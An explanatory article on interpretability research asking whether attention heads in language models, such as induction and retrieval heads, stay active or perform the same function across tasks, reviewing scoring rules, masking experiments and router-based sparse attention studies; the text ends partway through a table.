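# Do attention heads in language models behave the same way across tasks?

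## What is an attention head, and what would make one task-invariant?

An attention head is one of many parallel units inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer handles text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, a head selects which earlier tokens to copy information from. The heads are arranged in layers. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still study because of its modest size, has 144 heads, and larger models have hundreds or thousands.

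Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have named many attention heads and described what they do. They disagree about whether a head's function stays the same across tasks. Some studies report a fixed core of heads that retrieves information from the input whatever the task. In others, heads that are active on one task are inactive on another. "Task-invariant" means unchanged from task to task, and much of the disagreement comes from not specifying which property of the head stays unchanged.

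### How one head works

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with eight heads in each attention layer. They noticed that individual heads seemed to learn different tasks.

Inside the model every token has a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call these running vectors the residual stream: a layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. A head begins by multiplying each token's vector by three matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token represents what to match, the key of an earlier token represents what that token offers for matching, and the value holds what the head will copy. For the current token $t$ and each token $j$ up to and including it, the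 head computes

$$a_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output $o_t$ is an average of the values, weighted by the attention weights $a_{t,j}$. The head multiplies this output by a final matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at token $t$, where later layers can use it. The transformer's other main component, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately, so only the heads move information between tokens.

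Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it writes. Queries and keys determine where it reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes. Training fixes all the matrices involved, so every head is invariant in the trivial sense that it applies the same function to every input. The open question is what that function does on different inputs.

Many recent models save memory by letting several query heads, each with its own queries and attention weights, share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. A layer with 32 query heads in groups of four has eight key-value heads, so a study that counts key-value heads will report a quarter as many heads as one that counts query heads in the same model. Switching off one key-value head also disables all four query heads in its group.

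In full attention, each token reads every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. Vaswani and colleagues suggested restricting each token to a neighbourhood of $r$ tokens. This cuts the work for a text of $n$ tokens from the order of $n^2$ to the order of $r \cdot n$, but information may need up to about $n/r$ layers to cross the text. Sparse attention is any method in which each token reads only a selected part of the earlier tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the attention weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, so surplus attention collects on an attention sink, usually the first token, whose value vector is close to zero.

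### Four meanings of "active"

Counting how often a head is active requires a rule for when it is active, and the rules in use measure different things.

One rule counts a head as active if it puts much of its attention on the tokens that matter. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, use a score of this type, taken from earlier work, to find heads that continue a repeated sequence. They feed the model a random sequence twice and measure how much attention each token in the second copy gives to the position just after its first occurrence. The usual test for retrieval heads, which attend to needed information in the input and help carry it to the output, is also based on attention.

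Another rule uses the size of the head's output. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages the length of the head's output vector across the tokens in a text. But a long vector may have no effect. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that two heads' contributions can cancel, because the model sums the outputs of all heads in a layer before adding them to the residual stream.

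Ablation tests a head's effect directly. The experimenter switches the head off, usually by setting its output to zero, and looks at what the model can no longer do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did this to all induction heads (the heads that continue repeated sequences) in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On a task of predicting synthetic token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, which suggests that the loss came from removing induction heads in particular, not just from removing that many heads.

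The remaining rule counts a head as active when a router gives it full attention. A router is a small trained network, used in some systems for long texts, that assigns each head full or sparse attention for each input. The rule therefore measures the router's prediction that a head needs the whole text, and only indirectly what the head does.

A head can be active by the attention rule but idle by the output rule, as a made-up case shows. A text contains "The code is 7142" and, shortly afterwards, "The code is". At the last token, a head puts 0.9 of its weight on "7142" (treated here as a single token) and 0.1 on the first token of the text, so it is active by the attention rule. Suppose the head's value vector has length 0.1 for "7142" and 0.05 for the first token. A weighted average of vectors cannot be longer than the weighted average of their lengths, a bound that *One Token Is Enough*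 (2026) uses for a related class of language models. The output's length is therefore at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095. If neighbouring heads write vectors of length 2, this head is idle by the output rule.

If "7142" now has a value vector of length 3, the output grows to about 2.7 and the head is active by both rules. Ablating it may still leave the answer unchanged, because a second head copies the same number. A router could also class the head as idle, because "7142" is only a few tokens back and sparse attention that keeps the most recent tokens would work just as well for this head.

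In real models too, choosing heads by size can give different results from choosing them by effect. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, compared two ways of finding the heads that GPT-2 small needs to complete a repeated name ("Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl", where the right continuation is "aire"). One was a pruning method that ranks heads by the size of their weights and activations. The other was path patching, which is related to ablation. The experimenter replaces a head's activity with its activity on a corrupted prompt, here one with "Tr" in place of "Cl", and checks whether the answer gets worse. Path patching picked 22 heads. The pruning method kept nine at the cut-off the researchers chose, and only three of those were among the 22.

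### Three kinds of invariance

A claim that attention heads are task-invariant can mean that the same heads matter in every task, that a head is active on an equal share of inputs in every task, or that a head does the same thing whenever something triggers it. Two well-studied types of head show why a finding about one of these kinds of invariance does not carry over to the others.

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one on any text, whether a novel or a list of random words. It is therefore invariant in both operation and frequency under the attention rule.

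An induction head completes repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues traced the mechanism in a small two-layer model. A previous-token head in the first layer adds to B's vector a record that A preceded it. The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from those records, so the query from the new A matches the key at B. One-layer models cannot combine two heads in this way, so they have no induction heads.

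*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise the probability of that token coming next. This rule holds whatever the tokens are, so the operation is about as task-independent as one could ask.

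How often an induction head acts depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues found that when the current token has not occurred earlier, the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. Adler and colleagues saw the change from inactive to active in GPT-2 small, using 500 passages of 128 tokens, each presented twice in a row. For every head, they measured how far its output departed from a prediction based on its average behaviour over a large body of text. The departure rose sharply where the second copy began, and it rose most in a head already known to be an induction head.

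A separate comparison used only random tokens. The departure, averaged over all heads in the model, was 0.46 on prompts where a sequence repeated and 0.29 where nothing had repeated yet. Because both conditions used the same kind of random text, the gap is hard to attribute to subject matter. However, the departure measures unusual behaviour, which is not quite the same as activity by any of the four rules.

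An induction head should therefore be active often in a task full of recurring names and mostly inactive in one where nothing recurs. Researchers can correctly call it task-dependent if they count the inputs on which it is active, or task-invariant if they examine the operation it performs.

A head's activity can also be constant across tasks but vary across inputs. For example, a head might be active on 40% of the inputs in each of ten tasks, yet whether it is active at all depends heavily on the input.

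Whether a head counts as important depends partly on what the task requires. Andersen and colleagues separate *context-sensitive* heads, whose attention pattern appears only when a certain arrangement of tokens is present, from *task-critical* heads, which the model needs to solve the task. Induction heads are context-sensitive. They rely on the output of previous-token heads, which can therefore be task-critical without being context-sensitive.

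Andersen and colleagues built a contrastive version of the pruning method, which scores heads by how much their activations change between an intact prompt and a corrupted one. A head that behaves the same on both prompts scores close to zero, however much the model's performance depends on it. They tried both versions on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought a drink for" with the name of the person who receives the drink. Path patching had found 21 heads for this task. The ordinary version recovered 17 of them, the contrastive version 16, and the two together 19, so each found heads that the other missed. A study that detects heads only by contrast will tend to overlook constantly active heads, which are the best candidates for a task-invariant core.

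Which heads count as important also depends on the threshold. When Andersen and colleagues ran path patching on the name-completion task under sixteen combinations of two thresholds, the important set ranged from 8 to 107 of the model's 144 heads. The 8 heads restored about 49% of the model's preference for the right answer, and the 107 heads restored about 95%. Two tasks may therefore share most of their important heads under a loose threshold but few under a strict one, even though the model is the same.

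Whether a head performs the same operation across tasks depends partly on how the operation is described. Olsson and colleagues report that heads they had identified by literal copying also seemed to take part in more abstract pattern completion, where the earlier passage only resembles the present one. In GPT-2, several heads that earlier work classified as name movers, which copy a name from the input to the output, also have intermediate scores (0.15 to 0.45) on Adler and colleagues' induction test. Such a head could be described as doing one job or two, and a broad enough description will make almost any head look invariant.

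### "Universal" and "sparse"

In this literature, "universal" can describe a type of head that appears in model after model, or a universally active head, which is a particular head in one model that counts as active on nearly all inputs of every task tested. Induction heads are universal in the first sense, since Olsson and colleagues found them in transformers of every size they examined, provided the model had more than one layer. They are poor candidates for the second, given how they behave on text without repetition.

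"Sparse" can describe how few heads a task needs or how few tokens a head attends to. Andersen and colleagues use "sparsity" in the first sense, for the share of a model's heads that a task does not need. They found that GPT-2 small needs 5 of its 144 heads to choose between "he" and "she" after a name, a sparsity of 0.97. A universally sparse head is sparse in the second sense, meaning that a router assigns it sparse attention on nearly all inputs of every task tested. It may still do essential work with the few tokens it attends to, as a previous-token head would.

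## Is there a core of retrieval heads that is active on every input?

A head that is active on every input would naturally belong to a core that stays the same across tasks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported such heads in two language models in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. Across about 600 tests per model, 12 heads in one model and 36 in the other copied something from the input every time. The paper also introduced the term "retrieval head" and a score for finding these heads, which several later studies have adopted. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

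### The retrieval score

The score comes from the Needle-in-a-Haystack test, in which the model reads a long text (the haystack) containing one unrelated sentence (the needle), then answers a question whose answer appears only in the needle. One needle was a sentence about San Francisco, which named eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather as the city's best activity. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the model could not answer from its own knowledge, so a correct answer had to come from the input.

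The model writes its answer one token at a time, always choosing the most probable next token. At each step, a head earns credit for a copy if it meets two conditions:

1. The token that the model is writing occurs in the needle.
2. The input token with the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and is the same token as the one being written.

Suppose the model is writing "sandwich". A head gets credit for that token if its attention peaks on "sandwich" in the needle. It gets none if its attention peaks on "Dolores" or on another "sandwich" elsewhere in the haystack.

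If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of needle tokens that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score on that test is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}.$$

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three sets of question, needle and haystack with 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 positions for the needle. They call a head a retrieval head if its final score, the average over all tests, exceeds 0.1.

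This rule measures only attention, so it doesn't show whether the head's output affects the answer. It also depends on the model getting the answer right. If the model writes a word that is not in the needle, no head can score at that step, wherever it attends.

### Score and activation frequency

Wu and colleagues also define a head's activation frequency, the share of tests in which it copies at least one needle token. The two measures can differ widely. Take three invented heads and four tests, each with a ten-token needle:

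| Head | Tokens copied in the four tests | Retrieval score | Activation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 10, 8 | 36/40 = 0.9 | 4/4 = 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 5/40 = 0.125 | 4/4 = 1 |
| C | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10/40 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

All three heads score above 0.1, so they count as retrieval heads. Head A copies nearly the whole needle every time. Head B is active in every test but copies only a token or two, perhaps because it responds only to place names. Head C copies one needle completely and nothing from the other three.

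Wu and colleagues interpret a wide gap between the two measures as a sign that a head is sensitive to context, because such a head is often active but only on certain tokens. Head B fits that description. The revised version adds that a small gap suggests low sensitivity, which is not true in general. Head C has no gap, yet its activity depends more on the input than that of the other two heads.

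A head's score equals its frequency multiplied by the average share of the needle that it copies when active. That is 1 × 0.125 for head B and 0.25 × 1 for head C. The gap between a head's frequency and its score therefore reflects how much of the needle the head leaves out when it is active. Only the frequency itself shows how consistently the head is active from one input to the next.

A head can also reach a frequency close to 1 while copying only a minority of the needle tokens. A head that copied each token independently with probability 0.3 would be active in about 97% of tests with ten-token needles ($1 - 0.7^{10}$) and in more than 99.9% with twenty-token needles, but its retrieval score would be only 0.3 in both cases. Real heads do not pick tokens at random, but a longer needle still gives every head more chances to count as active.

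### What the tests found

Wu and colleagues tested models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), ranging from 6 to 34 billion parameters and including one mixture-of-experts model with eight 7-billion-parameter experts. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied a needle token, and another 25% to 52% scored above 0 but no higher than 0.1. The remaining heads, about 3% to 6%, were retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues reported in the 2024 version of the paper that under 5% of heads scored above 0.5, and changed this to between 0.1% and 0.8% in the revised version.

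Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 with additional training on long texts, has 12 heads with an activation frequency of 1, about 1.2% of its 1,024 heads. Yi-6B-200K, another model trained to handle long texts, has 36. Weaker retrieval heads in both models were active only on some needles or some parts of a needle.

A model's retrieval heads mostly kept their role when developers trained it further. The retrieval scores of heads in Llama-2-7B correlated at 0.84 with those in its long-text version, and the scores in Qwen1.5-14B correlated at 0.87 with those in its chat version. The correlation was 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that appears to derive from Mistral-7B. Between models from different families, every correlation was below 0.1.

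The low correlations between families are weak evidence about what the heads do. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so two separately trained models could have equivalent retrieval heads in different positions and a correlation near zero. The high correlations within families are more informative, because a variant inherits its heads from its base model. But a correlation can stay high while every score rises, which would push more heads over a fixed threshold.

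In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model, through training on 200 billion tokens that extended its maximum text length from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. They identified retrieval heads with the 2024 method. As training went on, the average score of the original retrieval heads rose and more heads qualified, so the original group persisted and grew. This is compatible with the finding of Wu and colleagues, who claimed only that small-scale further training leaves the heads nearly unchanged.

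A partial replication by an independent researcher, the preprint *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026), also found retrieval heads in newer models. It hid random five-character passphrases in passages from public-domain books. It used a simpler scoring rule, crediting a head if its attention at the position where the answer begins peaked anywhere on the needle. With the same cut-off of 0.1, retrieval heads made up 4.1% of all heads in Llama-2-7B, 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, 7.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% in OLMo-2-7B.

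The list of retrieval heads depended heavily on the scoring rule. Bayram also scored heads by how much they attended to the needle while the model was writing the answer, a stricter measure that is closer to the original. The two rules' lists had a Jaccard similarity (the overlap divided by the union) of 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B. If the lists were of equal length, they shared about 36% of their heads in Qwen and 64% in OLMo. The task was the same under both rules, so two studies can identify different core heads even if every head behaves the same way in both.

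### What happens without these heads

To test whether models need their retrieval heads, Wu and colleagues masked them, starting with the highest-scoring, and ran needle tests that they had not used to score the heads. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 out of 100 with its top 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Masking the top 50, or about 5% of all heads, lowered the scores of all three models in this comparison to below 50. Bayram found that masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

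As Wu and colleagues masked more heads, the answers first became incomplete, for example naming the park but leaving out the sandwich. With still more heads masked, the models increasingly gave fluent but false answers, such as going to the beach. The 12 always-active heads in Llama-2-7B-80K are described as the strongest. If that means they are its 12 highest-scoring heads, then masking the top 20 removed them all. The model still scored 63.6, so in that case the weaker heads must be able to do some of the retrieval.

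Even the strongest retrieval heads can be inactive on some inputs. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first tokens of the text, the attention sink. The example in the paper includes head 19 in layer 16, which Wu and colleagues elsewhere name as a consistently active head in Llama 2 7B. "Always active" therefore refers only to the roughly 600 scoring tests, and such a head may be inactive on other inputs.

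The other masking experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on tasks beyond the needle test. For extractive question answering, where the answer has to come from a given text, Wu and colleagues took recent news articles and had GPT-4 write questions about them. They also tried three existing benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions with four options) and MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts). The model answered these either directly or with chain-of-thought, meaning that it wrote out its reasoning first. The revised version reports these scores, all on a scale of 0 to 100:

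| Task | No masking | 50 retrieval heads masked | 50 random heads masked | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, chain-of-thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MuSiQue, chain-of-thought | 11.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
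| MMLU, direct answer | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

The result is clearest on the news questions. Masking retrieval heads left scores 9.2 and 23.1 points lower than masking the same number of random heads, and masking random heads made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues had picked the retrieval heads because they copied a planted sentence, but these heads also mattered for answering questions about ordinary articles.

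The chain-of-thought results are harder to interpret because masking random heads also did considerable damage. On GSM8K, masking 100 random heads more than halved the score, while masking 100 retrieval heads reduced it to nearly zero. The errors shown in the paper suggest that this happened because the model, without its retrieval heads, ignored quantities stated in the problem or made up its own. On MMLU, the difference between the two kinds of masking shrank to 4.5 points at 100 heads, when the model without retrieval heads was at chance level. On MuSiQue, the differences were small and the scores low throughout.

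Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads matter little when the model answers from its own knowledge. Only the direct answers on MMLU support this, since masking 100 retrieval heads there did no more harm than masking 100 random ones. On GSM8K, the unmasked model got just 2.5% right without writing out its reasoning, so masking could hardly lower its score.

These experiments show that heads chosen on one task can matter in others. But every experiment ranked heads using needle tests, so the results don't establish whether those heads are the most important ones for the other tasks. A ranking based on school mathematics might have put different heads at the top.

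### Stable scores in two Qwen3 models

RTPurbo, a 2026 method for processing long texts with less computation, relies on the assumption that retrieval heads stay the same from input to input. Its developers worked with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B for programming and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Think for reasoning. They used a single long calibration sequence to score every query head on how strongly it retrieves information from far back in the text. In the programming model, they labelled the top 210 of 1,536 heads, or about 14%, as retrieval heads.

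While the model processes its input, the retrieval heads keep full attention, and the other heads attend only to the first four tokens and a window of 8,192 tokens. When the model generates its answer, the retrieval heads also switch to sparse attention, each attending to just enough tokens to cover a set share of its attention.

The developers report that each head's score stays highly consistent across documents, and they call head behaviour "input-agnostic". They conclude that one long sequence is enough to classify the heads permanently. Their head-by-head analysis includes maps of the scores but gives neither a correlation nor the number of documents, so it is hard to judge how wide a range of text the claim covers. It also does not break the scores down by task. Stable scores across texts come close to showing that the same heads stay in the group, but they are weaker evidence of how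 often each head is active.

RTPurbo's accuracy is indirect evidence for such a core, because one fixed list of heads worked for several kinds of task with little or no loss. RULER is a set of long-text tests that includes finding needles, counting words, tracing variables and answering questions. On nine of these tests, RTPurbo averaged 90.0 at a length of 32,000 tokens, compared with 89.65 for the unmodified model with full attention. At 64,000 tokens, RTPurbo averaged 85.49 and the unmodified model 86.23. Both versions solved 86.67% of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions.

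This does not show that the original model used the same heads for all of them. After choosing the heads, the developers retrained the model for about 600 steps to match the original's predictions, so it may have learned to work with the fixed list. The heads outside the list also kept a large window. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that the developers also used, the model's outputs average only about 10,000 tokens, so much of a typical problem fits inside that window.

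When the developers cut the share of retrieval heads from 15% to 10%, accuracy on MMLU-Pro mathematics fell from 88.2 to 79.3, while accuracy on a needle test with several similar needles fell only from 98.8 to 97.4. Raising the share to 30% barely improved either result. The heads ranked between the top 10% and the top 15% were therefore much more important for mathematics than for finding needles, even though they were selected by a retrieval score.

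The selected heads also differ in how much text they read. In a 64,000-token text, head 31 in layer 43 needed only 21 tokens to cover 90% of its attention, while head 25 in layer 24 needed 24,621. The contrast persisted at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so the difference seems to be lasting. Even if the list of heads stays fixed, the amount of text each one reads can change with the task. In layer 25 of the programming model, retrieval heads read an average of 469 tokens in a 32,000-token text when there was a single needle to find, but 2,462 when the text contained several similar ones.

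The developers warn that their division of heads may work less well in models whose heads are less specialised or on very different material. They tested mainly Qwen3 models, which is an important limitation given the 2026 claim that retrieval heads stay fixed in Qwen3 but change with the task in Llama 3.1.

### What "every context" covers

Wu and colleagues describe 12 heads as active in every context, but these contexts are all versions of one copying task. The 600 tests cover 200 combinations of length and position but only three sets of question, needle and haystack. They are good evidence that the heads stay active across distances and positions, but much weaker evidence that they stay active across different content. A head that responded to 70% of all possible needles would respond to all three by chance about a third of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$).

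In Mistral 7B, Wu and colleagues found the same retrieval heads whether they used 10 needles or 100, so the list does not depend on a few particular sentences. But this result is based on average scores, and a head can keep the same average while being inactive on some needles. Averages also hide changes within a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) applies the same copy criterion at each step and reports that the set of retrieving heads changes as the model writes.

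Testing more needles would not show whether the same heads are active on other tasks, because every needle test asks the model to find a sentence and repeat it. A head that always copies when there is something to copy may do nothing on a task that requires no copying, like an induction head on text that repeats nothing. The retrieval score cannot detect this because it is meaningless without a passage to reproduce. It also misses heads that help the model answer in words that do not appear in the text. Wu and colleagues give examples in which masking 100 retrieval heads ruins paraphrases of invented passages, so some of these heads appear to do more than literal copying, but there are too few examples to tell how many.

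In the revised version, Wu and colleagues suggest that the share of heads a model needs may depend on the task, and that tasks drawing on knowledge and reasoning might require far more heads than the needle test does. They cite earlier work that found only about 50% sparsity in general chat.

The highest-ranked heads can also change when the retrieval task doesn't involve copying. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selected heads for reranking, which is sorting documents by relevance to a query. In Llama-3.1 8B, none of the top eight reranking heads was among the top eight from the needle test, and in Mistral 7B only two were. With lists this short, a head that drops from eighth to ninth counts as a miss, so the two tasks may still share many heads further down the ranking.

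## Do Qwen3 models use fixed heads while Llama 3.1 shifts them by task?

The stable head scores that RTPurbo's developers reported came from Qwen3 models. In *Elastic Attention* (January 2026), Tang, Qiu and colleagues also concluded that Qwen3 relies on the same retrieval heads in every task, but they found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses different heads depending on the task.

The claim is about how often heads are active. A head is active on an input if a trained router gives it full attention, and its routing frequency is the share of inputs on which this happens. The study counts key-value heads, each of which serves four query heads in these models, so Qwen3-8B has 288 heads and Llama-3.1-8B has 256.

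### How the router assigns heads

Elastic Attention is a method for handling long texts with less computation. Tang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They froze each model's own weights, so every head kept its original matrices, and added a small router with about 270,000 parameters to each layer. For each input, the router works in three steps:

1. It takes the keys of the first 100 and last 100 tokens and pools them into a single vector for each key-value head.
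2. A small network, which Tang and colleagues call the task MLP, transforms these vectors so that they reflect the kind of task.
3. A second small network gives each head two scores, one for full attention and one for sparse attention. The higher score wins.

In one version of the method, a head using sparse attention reads only the first 128 tokens and the most recent 2,048. In the other, an existing technique called XAttention selects which blocks of text the head reads.

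Tang and colleagues chose the two ends of the text because instructions usually come at the beginning and the question at the end. When they gave the router more text, accuracy levelled off at 100 to 200 tokens. With longer excerpts, the share of sparse heads became more similar across tasks. The router therefore seems to respond mainly to how a task is worded. Information from the body of the document reaches it only if earlier layers have carried it into those 200 tokens. Inputs with the same instructions will give the router similar information, so its choices are more likely to vary between tasks than within them.

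The router also chooses only once per input, before the model starts its answer, so it can't detect the changes during the answer that *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* found in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

Tang and colleagues trained the router for 300 steps on question answering, summarization, code completion and in-context learning (tasks that the model has to pick up from examples in the prompt). The router had to keep the model's predictions accurate while bringing the share of sparse heads close to a target. In simplified form, it minimised

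$$L = L_{\text{language}} + \lambda_1 (s - t) + \lambda_2 (s - t)^2 ,$$

where $L_{\text{language}}$ is the usual error in predicting text, $s$ is the share of heads on sparse attention and $t$ is the target share. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the cost of missing the target, and training adjusted them separately for each type of task.

The target share of sparse heads was 1.0, meaning every head, for summarization, code completion and in-context learning, and 0.7 for question answering. These targets were loose. In the version with a fixed window, the finished router for Qwen3-8B put only 78% of heads on sparse attention for code.

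The targets pushed the router to use fewer full-attention heads on some types of task than on others, so part of the variation between tasks comes from the training set-up. But the formula directly controls only how many heads are sparse. It influences which heads are sparse only through the effect on the model's predictions.

### The pilot test on Llama 3.1

The division of tasks into two groups came from a pilot test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tang and colleagues chose the target values of 1.0 and 0.7 separately, by trial, to balance accuracy against speed. For the pilot test, they ranked the model's heads on a needle test, moved a growing share of them to sparse attention and ran LongBench, a benchmark with six types of long-text task. There was no router in this test. The scores below are percentages of the score with full attention in every head:

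| Share of heads made sparse | Questions on one document | Multi-hop questions | Summarization | In-context learning | Synthetic tasks | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.4 | 96.2 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 92.3 | 99.1 |
| 20% | 71.3 | 73.8 | 98.0 | 93.8 | 81.3 | 98.5 |
| 30% | 61.9 | 69.1 | 96.2 | 91.8 | 59.3 | 98.1 |
| 50% | 58.0 | 64.3 | 93.0 | 87.3 | 45.3 | 99.5 |
| 100% | 56.5 | 61.5 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 48.0 | 99.5 |

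Scores fell steeply on single-document questions, on multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts, and on synthetic tasks such as counting passages or finding a particular one. Scores on code barely changed even when every head was sparse, presumably because the relevant lines are often close by. Tang and colleagues concluded that tasks are either sparsity-sensitive or sparsity-robust, and that a router only has to distinguish between these two groups.

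It is not entirely clear which heads were made sparse first. The main text describes replacing retrieval heads progressively, which suggests that the highest-ranked heads went first. In the appendix, those heads keep full attention the longest, so they would go last. The results fit the main text better, because nearly all the damage to question answering came from making the first 30% to 40% of heads sparse. If the lowest-ranked heads had gone first, this would mean that question answering hardly needs the heads that attend most to the needle.

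The ranking also differs from the one Wu and colleagues used. The main text refers to activation frequency, but the formula in the appendix averages the attention from the last input token to the needle, so a head can rank highly without copying anything.

If the highest-ranked heads were indeed made sparse first, then heads chosen on one task mattered in three other types of task. That would suggest that tasks share some important heads in Llama 3.1, the model whose important heads supposedly change with the task. The evidence is weak because Tang and colleagues did not compare these heads with randomly chosen ones, and making any large group of heads sparse might do similar damage. The three affected types of task also all involve finding specific information in a text, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of task.

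### Single-task and pooled frequency

The evidence for a difference between Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 comes from heatmaps of how often the routers give each head full or sparse attention. Tang and colleagues ran the routers on LongBench-E, a version of LongBench with the same six task categories and texts of varying lengths. Each cell in a heatmap represents one head, with dark red for nearly always full attention, dark blue for nearly always sparse attention, and paler colours for frequencies in between.

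It matters whether a map gives frequencies for one task or for all six together. Take three invented heads, and suppose that every task has the same number of inputs:

| Head | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Pooled frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

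Head A is always active. Whether head B is active depends entirely on the task. Head C is active equally often on every task, but whether it is active on a given input depends on something about that input. B and C have the same colour on a pooled map, so readers can distinguish them only by their frequencies on individual tasks.

Pooling hides less variation between tasks when the pooled frequency is close to 0 or 1. With six equally large tasks and a pooled frequency of $p$, a head's frequency on any one task must be at least $1 - 6(1 - p)$. A head with a pooled frequency of 0.99 therefore reaches at least 0.94 on every task. At 0.95, the minimum drops to 0.70, so a head could look nearly universal while missing three in ten inputs on one task.

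The mix of inputs also affects the pooled figure. If three-quarters of all inputs came from the three tasks on which B is active, B's pooled figure would be 0.75 instead of 0.5, even though its behaviour had not changed.

### What the heatmaps show

In the pooled map for Qwen3-8B, Tang and colleagues found that one group of heads was consistently active and another was consistently sparse, a pattern they call "structural universality". The pooled map for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no universally active heads. A map of Llama on a single task did have strongly active heads, so they inferred that Llama's active heads change with the context.

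The pooled maps support part of this claim. A dark red head in the Qwen3-8B map is active on nearly all inputs of nearly every task, and an equally consistent Llama head would also be dark red. If the colours are accurate, only the Qwen3-8B router has such heads.

Tang and colleagues go further and say that Llama reallocates its attention according to the task. Comparing the two Llama maps gives this some support, because a head with a frequency near 1 on one task and a middling pooled frequency must be less active on other tasks, as head B is. But a map of one task can't show which heads are active on the others, or whether new heads take over. Some of Llama's heads could also vary from input to input within a task, as head C does.

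There is no single-task map for Qwen3-8B. We don't need one to know that its universally active heads are active in every task, but without one we can't tell whether the heads that are active only some of the time switch between tasks, as Llama's heads are said to do.

The maps also show each head's frequency only as a colour. Tang and colleagues do not report the frequencies themselves, the number of universally active heads or the cut-off for calling a head universal. A Llama head with a frequency of 0.85 on every task would be highly consistent, but it might look too pale to count as universal. Tang and colleagues also do not say which version of sparse attention the maps come from.

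### Qwen3 also switches heads between tasks

Tang and colleagues do publish one set of numbers that bears directly on the claim. For each category of LongBench-E, they report the average share of heads on sparse attention:

| Model and type of sparse attention | Questions on one document | Questions on several documents | Summarization | In-context learning | Synthetic tasks | Code | Highest minus lowest |
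|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fixed window | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed window | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed window | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
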